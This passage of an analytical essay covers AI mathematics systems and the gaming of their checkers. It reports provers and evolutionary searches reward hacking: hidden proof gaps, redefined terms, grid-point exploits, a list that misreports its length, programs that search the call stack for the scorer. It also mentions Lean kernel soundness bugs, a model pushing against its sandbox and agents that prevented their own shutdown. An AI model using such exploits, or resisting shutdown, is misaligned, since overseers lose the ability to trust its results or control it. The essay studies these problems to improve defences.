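| Navier–Stokes | Could run code | Not mentioned by Quanta | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean; 130 billion tokens | Direction by OpenAI's mathematicians |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean; other tools not stated | Not stated | Not stated | About six weeks; tokens not stated | Extensive mathematical guidance |

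### From a successful proof to a low risk

The table shows that AlphaProof fits the description of a system that interacts only with a checker fairly well, but the systems behind the zeta, Fermat and Navier–Stokes results do not. This weakens the argument that mathematics AI is safe because it has no other access. A defender of the systems could instead argue that if Claude's subagents had a shell and a web connection for a day and a half, and used them only for mathematics, that is real evidence of restraint. AlphaProof's failure to rent extra machines is not evidence about its inclinations, because it had no way to rent them.

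I expect most of those thousands of commands and files are what they appear to be, but that isn't enough to support the argument.

Its strength depends on whether the agents had a worthwhile opportunity to misbehave and whether anyone would have noticed and reported it.

Both companies wrote their accounts to announce a success. Anthropic was fairly candid about failures, including the 650 useless ideas and the abandoned first attempts at Fermat, but these were mathematical failures, which are not very embarrassing. Companies may report other kinds of trouble elsewhere. OpenAI used a document about safety to disclose that the model behind the unit distance result had pushed against its sandbox, and a reader who followed only the theorems could easily miss it.

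Some evidence comes from outside the companies. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, so he is well placed to hear of such attempts, though he is less likely to hear of those that failed inside a company and never reached a published proof. His observation also doesn't show whether an agent took extra computing power.

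The certificate for the Riemann proof gives no evidence against resource acquisition. A system that stayed within its budget and one that ran part of its search on stolen machines could produce identical Lean files, and both files would meet all four criteria. Certification does give very good evidence that nobody passed off a false theorem as a true one, which rules out one kind of evaluator gaming.

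Success can even count slightly the other way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 10% chance of finding a proof on its own budget and a 20% chance if it secretly takes more computing power. Suppose also that people initially think there is a 1% chance that it would do so. Once they learn that it found a proof, they should raise that to

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.20}{0.01\times 0.20+0.99\times 0.10}\approx 0.02,$$

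or about 2%. The change is small, and direct evidence about the run could easily outweigh it. But a valid proof on its own can't lower the estimate if extra computing makes proofs easier to find.

The argument over Navier–Stokes raises a question about process that a proof can't answer. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used OpenAI's models in his work with Alpöge on related problems. Quanta Magazine reported that he appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have gained access to that work and benefited from it. OpenAI said that rumours of the pair's progress had inspired its effort, and the parties gave different accounts of what happened between them. Lean's check of the proof gives the same result whichever account is right. Records of what the agents opened and downloaded would help settle the matter. Similar records from the zeta and Fermat runs, including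 any requests that the software refused, would show how much those agents needed to be restrained.

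## Whether proof checkers can be gamed

People rely on a Lean certificate to show that a theorem is true, even though it can't show how a system found the proof. That reliance makes the checker worth attacking, especially for a system that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its file.

### From a theorem to a blue tick

Lean's editor marks an accepted proof with a blue double tick. The tick is good evidence for the intended theorem only if the formal statement matches that theorem, nothing is hidden in the code that builds the proof, and the kernel checks every step correctly. People can also run an independent checker, a second program that checks the proof as the kernel does.

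A wrong statement can get past any checker, as with the mistyped conjecture about even numbers. Another example is the twin prime conjecture, that pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13, never run out. A correct formal version would be

$$\text{for every } n \text{ there is a } p > n \text{ such that } p \text{ and } p+2 \text{ are both prime.}$$

If someone leaves out "$> n$", the statement requires only one such pair, and $p=3$ proves it for every $n$. The file could still use the famous conjecture's name. The assumptions before a theorem can also be faulty. Rute (2025), who works on AI for theorem proving, mentions proofs that look believable only because the variables before the theorem are inconsistent. If a file assumes that a number is greater than 5 and less than 3, every statement about that number follows, because no such number exists.

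In a milder case, the company Harmonic announced in November 2025 that its system Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124. AI CERTs' *AI Startup Tackles Mathematics with Verified Erdős Proof* reports that the machine-checked proof covered a weaker form of the problem, and that experienced researchers pointed to subtle differences between published versions. *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's collection of formally stated problems, invites corrections to statements that don't match the original.

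A system that writes its own formal statement can go wrong in more ways. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one without proving that the two are equivalent. If people set the statement in advance, the system can exploit only their mistakes.

The next possible weak point is the code that builds the proof. Lean expands its tactics into explicit steps for the kernel. Users can define new commands that change the meaning of later parts of the file. In principle, a file could display the twin prime conjecture on screen while sending the kernel a proof that 1 + 1 = 2.

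A more ordinary failure is a gap in a proof. Lean users can write "sorry" in place of a proof they haven't finished, and Lean lets them continue with a warning. It records the gap as an extra axiom, an assumption with no proof. According to the Lean manual, the blue tick appears even when a theorem depends on an earlier result with a gap in it. Users can check for this with a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. Any axiom other than Lean's three standard ones needs an explanation.

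Listing a proof's assumptions may not reveal a fault in the kernel. If the kernel has a soundness bug, meaning that it accepts a step that doesn't follow, someone may be able to prove that 0 = 1. From that contradiction they can prove anything, including both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. An independent checker will catch the false proof unless it has the same bug or another one that lets the same proof through.

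### Bugs that people went looking for

In March 2026, a researcher directing Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, another widely used proof checker, and none in Lean's official kernel. About four months later, one was found in Lean's kernel too.

On 22 July Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), only a program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

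Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Collatz guessed that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Brossard (2026) reports in a security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, that Lean's kernel accepted the disproof and that the axiom list was empty. The disproof also passed nanoda, the main independent checker.

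Two unrelated bugs made this possible, according to the project's own account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's kernel failed to examine one part of a complicated kind of definition. Nanoda did examine that part, but Kumar used a week-old version that lacked a different check. The file was built so that the old nanoda would accept what Lean's kernel overlooked. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a falsehood and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

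People directed much of this. Kumar co-wrote Candle, a proof checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. His company uses Candle, and he published the false disproof as a cheeky part of the company's launch. An AI model helped him, but the published accounts don't include his instructions to it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the idea came from the model. The accounts do show that a person chose to present the result as a disproof of a famous conjecture. The case is therefore poor evidence that AI systems cheat unprompted.

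It is better evidence of what models can do with a person guiding them. Kumar believes the close timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Breitner hypothesizes that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs of this kind. The failed search in March fits that hypothesis. The bug was almost certainly present then, since Brossard lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected.

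The Lean release notes for 10 August list fixes for three soundness bugs besides the two from July, and a change that may have fixed another. Eleven days later Lean closed a further loophole in how the kernel handles definitions. Probably the kernel had more faults than its users thought, and people had also started looking harder for them. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a reply to the Collatz case on Lawrence Paulson's blog Machine Logic, notes that soundness bugs have turned up in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle, which Paulson created.

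Some faults lie outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a flaw the firm found while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or by running compiled code. The two methods gave different answers for one operation on text, and the firm used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines with a blue tick beside them. A reader could detect the trick from the axiom list, because a proof that relies on compiled code shows an extra axiom.

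### Cheating that nobody asked for

The clearest unprompted cases come from training. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that the smaller version of its theorem prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had passed some problems by using a flaw in Lean. Under certain conditions Lean failed to flag a gap, so an unfinished proof looked complete. DeepSeek had not trained the model to look for bugs.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often this happens. They ran the model on 659 problems from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, and listed the axioms behind every proof that Lean accepted. In some runs the model made many separate attempts. In others a guided search proposed intermediate steps and tried to prove the theorem from each. It used the share of accepted attempts and a language model's rating of each step to decide where to look next.

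| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems "solved" | Solutions with a hidden gap | Share with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 32 | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| Separate attempts | 128 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 41% |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 43% |

With 128 attempts, the share of fake proofs is almost the same with and without the search, even though the search counts a fake as a success. The search seems to find more proofs, both real and fake, although these are single runs with small counts. Vamshi and Yang also don't attribute the fakes to the search.

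Two other provers produced no such proofs in any of the tests. DeepSeek's model had no success with the trick on two sets of physics problems. Vamshi and Yang suspect it didn't know the material well enough to set the trick up. So this looks like a habit one model picked up in training, presumably because it worked there, rather than something every prover does when a flaw is available.

A prover from the Chinese company Meituan went much further. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's success rate jumped around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, and the developers found that it was cheating. Their verifier checked that Lean accepted each file and that the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem. For example, a file could redefine "prime" to mean "greater than 1" before stating the twin prime conjecture,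 which would then look the same but be trivial to prove.

The developers wrote a stricter check that compares the structure of the whole file with the original problem, and retrained the model from step 80 with it. They tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems. The one that had learned to cheat passed the old checks 97.6% of the time and the new check 27.9%. The retrained model passed the new check 48.7% of the time, so the cheating had replaced a good deal of real proving. Retraining didn't remove the cheating completely, since about a fifth of the retrained model's attempts still passed the old checks and failed the new one.

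For all of this, the model needed only a flawed verifier and enough attempts to find the flaw by chance. It did not need a shell, a network or other agents.

These cases are in tension with Breitner's remark that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. He may have meant agents that set out to find a bug, and the Meituan model mostly exploited its developers' checks, which aren't part of Lean. But DeepSeek's model did rely on a flaw in Lean, so the remark doesn't hold for AI provers in general. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, has also described provers in training that try to cheat. Brossard quotes him as saying after the Collatz case, "This is going to keep happening." In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao complained more broadly that AIs with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it. The record with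 Lean is more mixed, since two of the three provers that Vamshi and Yang tested had clean audits.

Training a prover takes an enormous number of checks, so developers want each one to be fast, which makes the problem worse because fast checks leave things out. Axiom's *verify_proof*, the documentation for a fast checking service, states that the service trusts the Lean environment so that it can handle large volumes, and that a creative adversary could exploit this. It directs users with untrusted code to slower tools. Developers may therefore use their weakest verifier during training, when a system has the most chances to learn how to exploit it.

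### Checking a proof from someone you don't trust

The Lean manual calls code malicious if it goes out of its way to mislead the user, and it puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in that category. It recommends checking such proofs with a tool called comparator. The classification is advice about which checks to run and implies nothing about what the AI intended.

Listing the axioms is not enough on its own. In proposing a tool of this kind, Rute (2025) objected that the command that lists them is ordinary user-interface code and may have bugs. In 2023, Lean users had already discussed a proof of a falsehood for which the command listed no axioms. They weren't very alarmed, because few people then used Lean where someone might try to cheat, and the most realistic threat one of them could think of was an ambitious scientist committing fraud.

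Comparator works roughly like this:

1. Someone writes a challenge file that contains the theorem, in a form they trust, without a proof.
2. Comparator builds the untrusted solution inside a sandbox.
3. It exports the result as an inert file of definitions and proof steps.
4. It compares the exported theorem with the one in the challenge file and has the kernel check the proof afresh.

A file that redefines "prime" fails the comparison, and a hidden gap in the proof shows up as an extra axiom. But if the challenge file leaves out "$> n$", comparator will confirm a proof of the wrong theorem. Exporting the proof also doesn't protect against every kernel bug. The first July bug didn't affect comparator, but the Lean project warned that the Collatz one did.

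Using more kernels helps with the second weakness. Lean (2026) lists the official kernel, written in C++, along with nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust and lean4lean in Lean itself. Anyone can submit another to a public "arena", where a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug in at least one of them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, published after the Riemann proof, gives the usual reason for confidence, that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

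That is true of accidents, but an opponent doesn't need the same bug twice. Kumar's file used a different one in each checker. A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is strong enough to find kernel bugs at all, and that a strong system can beat any given kernel half the time. Each kernel then fails with probability $0.2\times 0.5 = 0.1$. If the failures were independent, two kernels would both fail with probability $0.1^2$, or 1%. But a system that beats one kernel has shown that it is strong, so the true figure is

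$$0.2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.05.$$

The second kernel halves the risk instead of cutting it to a tenth. In practice it should do somewhat better, because both kernels have to wrongly accept the same proof. But shared code and old versions raise the risk. The part of lean4lean that handles these definitions is a port of the official kernel's, so it had the Collatz bug too, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected Kumar's file.

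A stronger defence would be a checker with a proof that it follows the rules of its logic, such as Candle, which uses a different logic from Lean's. Mario Carneiro and others are working towards such a proof for lean4lean, but they have not yet formalized some of the complicated definitions that caused the Collatz bug. They are writing the proof in Lean, so a kernel bug could in principle let a mistake through, and it would make sense to check the finished proof with another checker as well. Even a perfect kernel would still depend on the compiler and the machine that runs it, and on a person to state the theorem correctly.

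### A bet on the next false proof

Two specialists in formal verification have bet $256 on how well all this will hold up. For the pessimist to win, someone must post a flawed AI-written Lean proof that passes comparator within a year of the bet's announcement. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time on the proof in public, and it must take at least 48 hours for anyone to find the flaw, which can be a bug or a subtle misstatement.

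Both expect more soundness bugs and expect AI systems to exploit them. The pessimist, who has worked in computer security, thinks that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models against Lean, and that this kind of training keeps producing models that cheat. He wonders whether OpenAI found some of the bugs it has reported to Lean's developers when a model cheated in training, though he offers no evidence.

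The other bettor reviews code for Mathlib and thinks people will spot a false proof quickly. Exploits tend to be brittle. The malformed definition in the Collatz file got past the kernel, but anyone who rewrote it as ordinary Lean code would have seen an error message. Investigators can also load comparator's exported file into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways without running the untrusted code.

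His argument is stronger for bugs than for misstatements, which he admits he has considered less. Comparator assumes the challenge file is correct, and stating a new result might require dozens of new definitions. The pessimist also benefits from the time limit, because 48 hours isn't long to search millions of lines for one odd definition. But a proof that claims to settle a famous conjecture will attract many suspicious experts, and many people have already read the statements of the standard conjectures. The terms also favour the optimist because a false proof that fooled everyone all year would not count, so a win for him could mean either that people catch false proofs quickly or that they missed one.

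### What a false certificate is worth

DeepSeek's and Meituan's provers each gamed the evaluator to get a pass they hadn't earned, but neither gained computing power or credentials by doing so. The same distinction appears in Brossard's severity rating for the Collatz bug, which lists a high impact on integrity, because an attacker can "prove" anything, and no impact on confidentiality or availability, because the bug itself exposes no secrets and shuts nothing down.

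A system can gain resources from a false certificate if somebody acts on it. Suppose a company installs any update to its login software that comes with a Lean proof that only authorised users can get in. A system that could forge the proof could get the company to install an update that lets it in. Brossard worries about such cases because the strictest international security certifications, which governments use for smart cards and military systems, among other things, demand formal proofs. He compares the bug to an attack on a software supply chain, in which one corrupted component spreads to everyone who builds on it. A forged proof could bring in money more simply by winning a prize that pays out automatically for a verified proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to trust machines because of their proofs would make certificates more valuable to forge.

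The other route to resources doesn't need a false certificate, because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean builds it. Someone who builds an untrusted proof on an ordinary laptop is running untrusted software, which could alter their copy of Lean or look for saved passwords even if the proof is valid and the kernel has no bugs. Comparator uses a sandbox partly for this reason. Developers who train a prover may check millions of files that nobody has read, so what else the checking machine can access matters a great deal. If that machine stores credentials for a cloud account, the prover might be able to use them to get more computers, and improving the kernel wouldn't prevent this.

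## How evolutionary search exploits automated scorers

Many people rely on Lean's kernel, so someone is likely to notice when it accepts an invalid proof. A scorer for evolutionary search often has only one user and is written for a single problem, perhaps in a few hours. The search then runs thousands of programs through the scorer and builds on the highest-scoring ones. If the scorer contains a mistake that raises scores, this process is well suited to finding programs that exploit it.

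### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, looks for mathematical objects that do well on some numerical measure, such as a dense packing. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe how it works. A person supplies a scorer and a simple starting program, and the system then repeats these steps:

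1. It keeps a population of programs along with their scores.
2. It picks some of the better programs and asks a language model to alter them, often with advice from the user.
3. The scorer runs each altered program for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and gives it a number.
4. The best of the new programs join the population.

In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program is a search procedure. It has 100 seconds to improve on the best object found so far, and it receives the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

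A group that included Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. The group also described a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some verifiers checked only finitely many points when a condition had to hold at infinitely many, such as a function being positive everywhere. Other set-ups relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

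A search can find such flaws even if its language model rarely writes exploits. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand altered programs contains an exploit. A run with 3,000 alterations then has about a 95% chance of producing at least one. If that program scores highly, the system will probably base later programs on it. A winning program that contains an exploit is therefore weak evidence that the model writes them often.

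### A function checked only at grid points

Suppose the task is to make $a$ as large as possible while keeping the function

$$f(x) = 1 + a\cos x + b\cos 2x$$

from ever going negative. The score is $a$, and the highest honest score is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.414. At $x = 135°$ the last term is zero and $f$ equals $1 - a/\sqrt{2}$, which is negative for any larger $a$. Setting $a=\sqrt{2}$ and $b=1/2$ reaches the limit, because $f$ is then equal to $(\cos x + 1/\sqrt{2})^2$, and a square is never negative.

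A scorer can't check every $x$, so suppose it checks every 30 degrees. It will accept $a = 1.464$ and $b = 0.536$. That function is almost zero at 120 and 150 degrees and positive at most of the other points it checks, but it dips below zero between those two angles.

| Spacing of the checks | Highest score the scorer accepts | Lowest value of that function |
|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees | 2.000 | −0.500 |
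| 30 degrees | 1.464 | −0.036 |
| 10 degrees | 1.420 | −0.004 |
| Honest optimum | 1.414 | 0 |

A finer grid makes the false gain smaller but harder to recognise. A score of 2 might make a mathematician suspicious, but 1.420 looks like a modest new record. Real records can beat the previous best by even less. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, give AlphaEvolve's score for packing 26 circles into a square as 2.6358 and the best human score as 2.6340, a difference of less than 0.1%.

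The search needs no information about the gaps to exploit them. An ordinary routine that nudges $a$ and $b$ in whichever direction raises the score will end up at 1.464. Adding 135 degrees to the list of checks would cap the score at 1.414, but choosing that angle requires already knowing the answer.

### Exploits in later program searches

AlphaEvolve's users have run into stranger exploits. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 11 outside mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months, and the mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments. AlphaEvolve can't modify the scorer, but one user reported a program that had created its own type of list and "updated the meaning of length". In Python, an object's own code can determine what length it reports. If a scorer rewards long lists, a program could return an object that holds three items and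 reports a length of a million. Making the scorer read-only doesn't prevent this, because the scorer relies on code that the program supplied.

Bäuerle and colleagues call the exploits a frequent failure but don't count them. One mathematician said that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often cheating.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, used three open-source systems of this kind on ten problems in computer engineering. One problem involved language models made up of many subnetworks, called experts, that each handle only some of the text. The program had to spread the experts' work evenly across processors. One candidate program balanced the work very well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The team then changed the scorer to require at least one working copy of every expert.

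In a second problem, the program had to place models on processors without exceeding a memory limit. A candidate deleted the variable that held the limit, caught the resulting error, and continued without the constraint. A third problem was to send data to several cloud regions as cheaply as possible. One candidate left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90%.

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, found a different exploit on the same data-sending problem. While a Python program is running, it can inspect the call stack, the list of functions that are waiting for it to finish. Some programs written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash searched the stack for functions with "sim", "eval" or "runner" in their names. They then tried to use the scorer's own functions to test many plans and pick the best one. The score was

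$$\frac{1}{1+\text{cost in dollars}}.$$

The best programs that didn't exploit the scorer scored about 0.01, which means a cost of about $99. The exploits typically scored above 0.015, or less than about $66. An exploit may find a cheap plan, but it isn't the scheduling method the researchers wanted, because it works only when it can consult the scorer.

Ishibashi and colleagues give the clearest figures on how often programs exploit the scorer. They replaced the single call to a language model with a coding agent that could read files, run tests and fix its own mistakes. The agents worked on packing 26 circles, where the score is the sum of the radii. A second agent inspected each finished program and removed any it judged to exploit the scorer. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, it flagged 7.8% of programs, and 16.6% when the coding agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. With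 the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, it flagged none. Without this filter, the stronger model's top score exceeded ten billion.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The difference between these two models is probably real, since the weaker one wrote about 200 programs over two runs in one condition and none was flagged. But two models, with two runs per condition, are weak evidence for a general trend, and the doubling from 7.8% to 16.6% could easily be due to chance.

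### When the scorer is a language model

Most mathematical proofs are written in ordinary language, and no simple program can grade those. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company MiniMax in which a language model called M3 writes, grades, repairs and ranks proofs. The system scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 US olympiad, above the human gold-medal threshold on both.

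The search resembles AlphaEvolve's, with proofs in place of programs. *MaxProof*, MiniMax's post about the same system, describes a typical configuration in which M3 writes 32 proofs and grades each one four times. In each round it picks four promising proofs and writes two new versions of each, one that repairs the argument and one that starts again from a different direction. The search stops after ten rounds, or as soon as two proofs get perfect grades. MiniMax requires two because a single perfect grade may be a mistake. A knockout tournament then picks the final proof, with three votes on each pair.

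MiniMax had come to distrust its graders while training an earlier model, M2. A single language model graded M2's proofs using a marking scheme, and the grades kept rising. MiniMax later compared them with an independent scorer's grades. The share of proofs graded high in training but low by the independent scorer had risen from 2.9% to 8.0%. The visible proofs had grown from 3,500 characters to 10,000. At first, about 80% opened with a phrase like "To prove", but by the end 90% opened with "We are given". M2 had also learned to write "it can be shown" at the hardest step.

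*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a simple account of how this can happen while training appears to go well. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of those accepted answers that are exploits. The share of all answers that are both accepted and correct is $p(1-q)$, and it changes at the rate

$$(1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q,$$

where a dot means the rate of change over time. The first term is the gain from rising acceptance and the second is the loss as exploits make up more of what the verifier accepts. To take invented figures, if $p$ rises from 50% to 80% while $q$ rises from 10% to 50%, correct answers fall from 45% to 40%. Someone who watched only the acceptance rate would think the model had improved a great deal.

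*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar result with a small model trained to grade mathematics answers. The model worked well for about 450 training steps, but then its rewards began to rise above those of a stronger grader. Rewards from a rule-based grader stayed close to the stronger grader's throughout.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models of three sizes on medical questions, with a weak model grading each answer against separate criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that a reference panel rejected rose by about 25 percentage points, with similar increases for all three sizes. This is some evidence against a general rule that more capable models cheat more. Perhaps the rule holds better for exploits that take skill to write than for a gradual drift towards whatever style a grader rewards.

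MiniMax designed the grading process for M3's training to avoid accepting bad proofs, even at the risk of rejecting good ones. Simple rules first give zero to outputs with known faults, such as excessive length. A model then rewrites each remaining proof in a standard format, so that style counts for less. Three graders with different set-ups mark the rewritten proof, and it receives the lowest of their marks. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a similarly strict grader that accepts a proof only if a model accepts it in all eight passes.

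If a single rejection fails a proof, and each pass independently rejects 5% of good proofs, eight passes will reject about a third of them. Extra passes also help less if they all miss the same errors, as with multiple proof checkers. MiniMax says its process noticeably slowed training but was one of its most effective ways of fighting reward hacking. M3's olympiad results are consistent with that, though they don't separate the effect of the graders from the effects of MiniMax's other changes.

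### Accidental and deliberate exploits

The routine that reaches 1.464 doesn't represent the scorer, but the model that wrote the program to search the call stack for "eval" probably expected to find an evaluator there. Exploits that don't represent the scorer are older than language models. In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to a 2020 collection about evolutionary computation, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 first-hand stories of unexpected behavior in machine learning. They argue that large general-purpose models can make the old problems much worse. They chose the stories for being surprising, so the collection can't show how common such behavior is.

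Code that has no legitimate use is good evidence that a model wrote an exploit knowingly. A scheduling method doesn't need to look for functions called "runner", and a list that misreports its length is hard to write by accident. It is less clear whether the missing memory limit was deliberate. Programmers often write code that catches errors and carries on, so a model might have carelessly dropped the variable while rewriting the file, and selection would then have favoured the result. The zero weights could also have started as a mistake.

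A program's history can help with these unclear cases. If an exploit grew over many generations, each with a slightly higher score, selection may be enough to explain it. An exploit that appears complete in a single change is more likely to be the model's idea, and any reasoning the model wrote at the time may show whether it was. MiniMax describes the change in M2's proofs as a slow drift, and its account does not require M2 to have had any notion of a grader.

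Researchers could get stronger evidence from experiments that rename the scorer's functions, hide its code, or tell the model that exploits don't count. These changes would affect an exploit that depended on the model's understanding of the scorer or the task, but not the routine that nudges $a$ and $b$. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5's cheating nearly disappeared under strict instructions, which suggests that its exploits depended on this kind of understanding.

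A model can also knowingly write an exploit without expecting anyone to object. In program search, the model is usually told to raise the score, and it may take that literally. So a deliberate exploit shows that the model understood something about the scorer, but doesn't by itself show that it intended to deceive anyone.

### What the remedies do

Exact mathematics is the best remedy where it is available. In the example with cosines, when $b$ is positive and $a$ is between 0 and $4b$, the lowest value of $f$ is

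$$1 - b - \frac{a^2}{8b}.$$

A scorer that calculates this number doesn't need a grid, and it would reject all three false records in the table. Many problems have no such formula, but a proof can sometimes serve as the check instead. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof that one of AlphaEvolve's constructions worked, and AlphaProof turned it into a Lean proof.

Programs can also exploit the small tolerance that scorers often allow because computers round most numbers. If circles in the 26-circle problem may overlap each other or the edge by 0.00001, a program can increase every radius by half that amount and raise its score by 0.00013. That equals the gap between two of the best scores in Ishibashi and colleagues' experiment, 2.63599 and 2.63586. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that its developers saw reward hacking on one task and then strengthened the scorers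 they had taken from OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. They then set the tolerance to zero to verify their final results.

Some remedies can hinder the search. Georgiev and colleagues found that scores that change smoothly sometimes guide AlphaEvolve better than scores that jump, and Cheng and colleagues recommend giving an invalid program a low score instead of nothing, since it may contain a good idea. But if a program loses one point for overlapping circles and gains three from the overlap, the search will produce overlapping circles. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's customers, recommends raising the penalty substantially when this happens. Another option is to use soft penalties during the search and a strict check on the winner.

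Google Cloud also recommends testing winning programs on held-out data, which the search never used. This is a good way to catch a program that has memorised its test cases. It may not reveal that a scorer measures the wrong thing, because a program that ignores 97% of the experts could also look well balanced on new data. For a problem with a single answer, such as the function above, the nearest equivalent is to check the answer at points that weren't on the original grid.

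Restricting what the model may edit removes some exploits. Cheng and colleagues compared small edits within a marked part of the program with rewrites of the whole file. They found that rewrites made reward hacking significantly more frequent and more subtle, but they don't give rates. If the memory limit had been kept outside the marked part, small edits could not have deleted it. Because small edits produce less variety, Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with them and allowing rewrites only when the search needs bigger changes.

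Google Cloud's guide goes further and recommends rejecting programs that use certain Python features, including the standard tools for inspecting the call stack. That would probably have stopped the search for "eval", but a program can return a list that misreports its length without using any of those features. A scorer can prevent that trick by copying the answer into an ordinary list before measuring its length.

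The guide also advises keeping the scoring code where the model can't see it. This should help against exploits that a model writes after reading the scorer, and Zhong and colleagues' experiment with hidden tests supports this. It won't prevent the false record of 1.464, which a search can reach without reading the scorer. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* takes the opposite approach and includes the scorer's code in every program the model edits, which makes it more important that the scorer is correct.

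A second agent that inspects programs can look for exploits nobody has listed in advance. Bäuerle and colleagues used one before each experiment to check the set-up for known weaknesses. They found it effective against common exploits, but new ones still appeared regularly during the search.

Ishibashi and colleagues ran their inspector during the search. They write that it improved the stronger model's results, but their figures don't show an improvement. Without the database, the best valid score was 2.63599 both with and without the inspector. With the database, adding the inspector lowered the best valid score from 2.63599 to 2.63110. The inspector also used part of a fixed budget, so the search produced about a quarter fewer programs. And because the inspector ran on the weaker of the two models, it may have missed some of the stronger model's better exploits.

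In the runs without an inspector, the researchers discarded scores above 3. That limit can't discard a valid result, because the circles' total area can't exceed the area of the square, which implies that the radii add up to at most $\sqrt{26/\pi}$, or about 2.88. Sakarvadia and colleagues' cut-off of 0.015 has no such proof behind it. They chose it after finding the exploits by reading programs, so it could discard a real breakthrough. Neither limit would catch an exploit that raised the score only slightly.

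### Resources from outside the task

None of these accounts describes a program that gained computing power, credentials or helpers from outside its task. The exploits used only what was already within reach, such as the program's own output, the file it was allowed to rewrite, or functions loaded alongside it. The deleted memory limit appears to have been part of the placement problem, so deleting it gave the program no extra memory to run in. The search through the call stack comes closer to gaining outside resources, because the program found and tried to use a tool that nobody had offered it, but that tool was part of the scorer already running the program.

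More computing power can speed up the search. On one problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve beat the previous record much sooner with 20 parallel threads than with 2. But the operator chooses the number of threads, and in the ordinary set-up the language model only supplies altered code.

An altered program might still gain a little time by starting a second process that keeps searching after its 100 seconds are up. Google Cloud recommends checking for programs that finish suspiciously quickly, because they may contain a memorised answer. Detecting the second process would require a separate check for processes still running after the time limit.

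The coding agents in Ishibashi and colleagues' experiment had much more freedom than a single altered program. Each could read and change files and run code in its workspace for up to an hour. The inspector had to decide whether the finished program exploited the scorer. Such an inspection, like Lean's check of a finished proof, can't show whose computer ran the search.

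## What agents sought when they could reach beyond the task

A coding agent with shell access and enough time can do more than improve its program. Developers and safety researchers have described agents that prevented their own shutdown, left a sandbox to publish a result, broke into another company's computers and apparently mined cryptocurrency. Omohundro and Bostrom expected agents to seek continued operation, access and resources as means to almost any goal. Whether these cases support that prediction depends on why the agents sought those things.

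### Maths problems and a shutdown script

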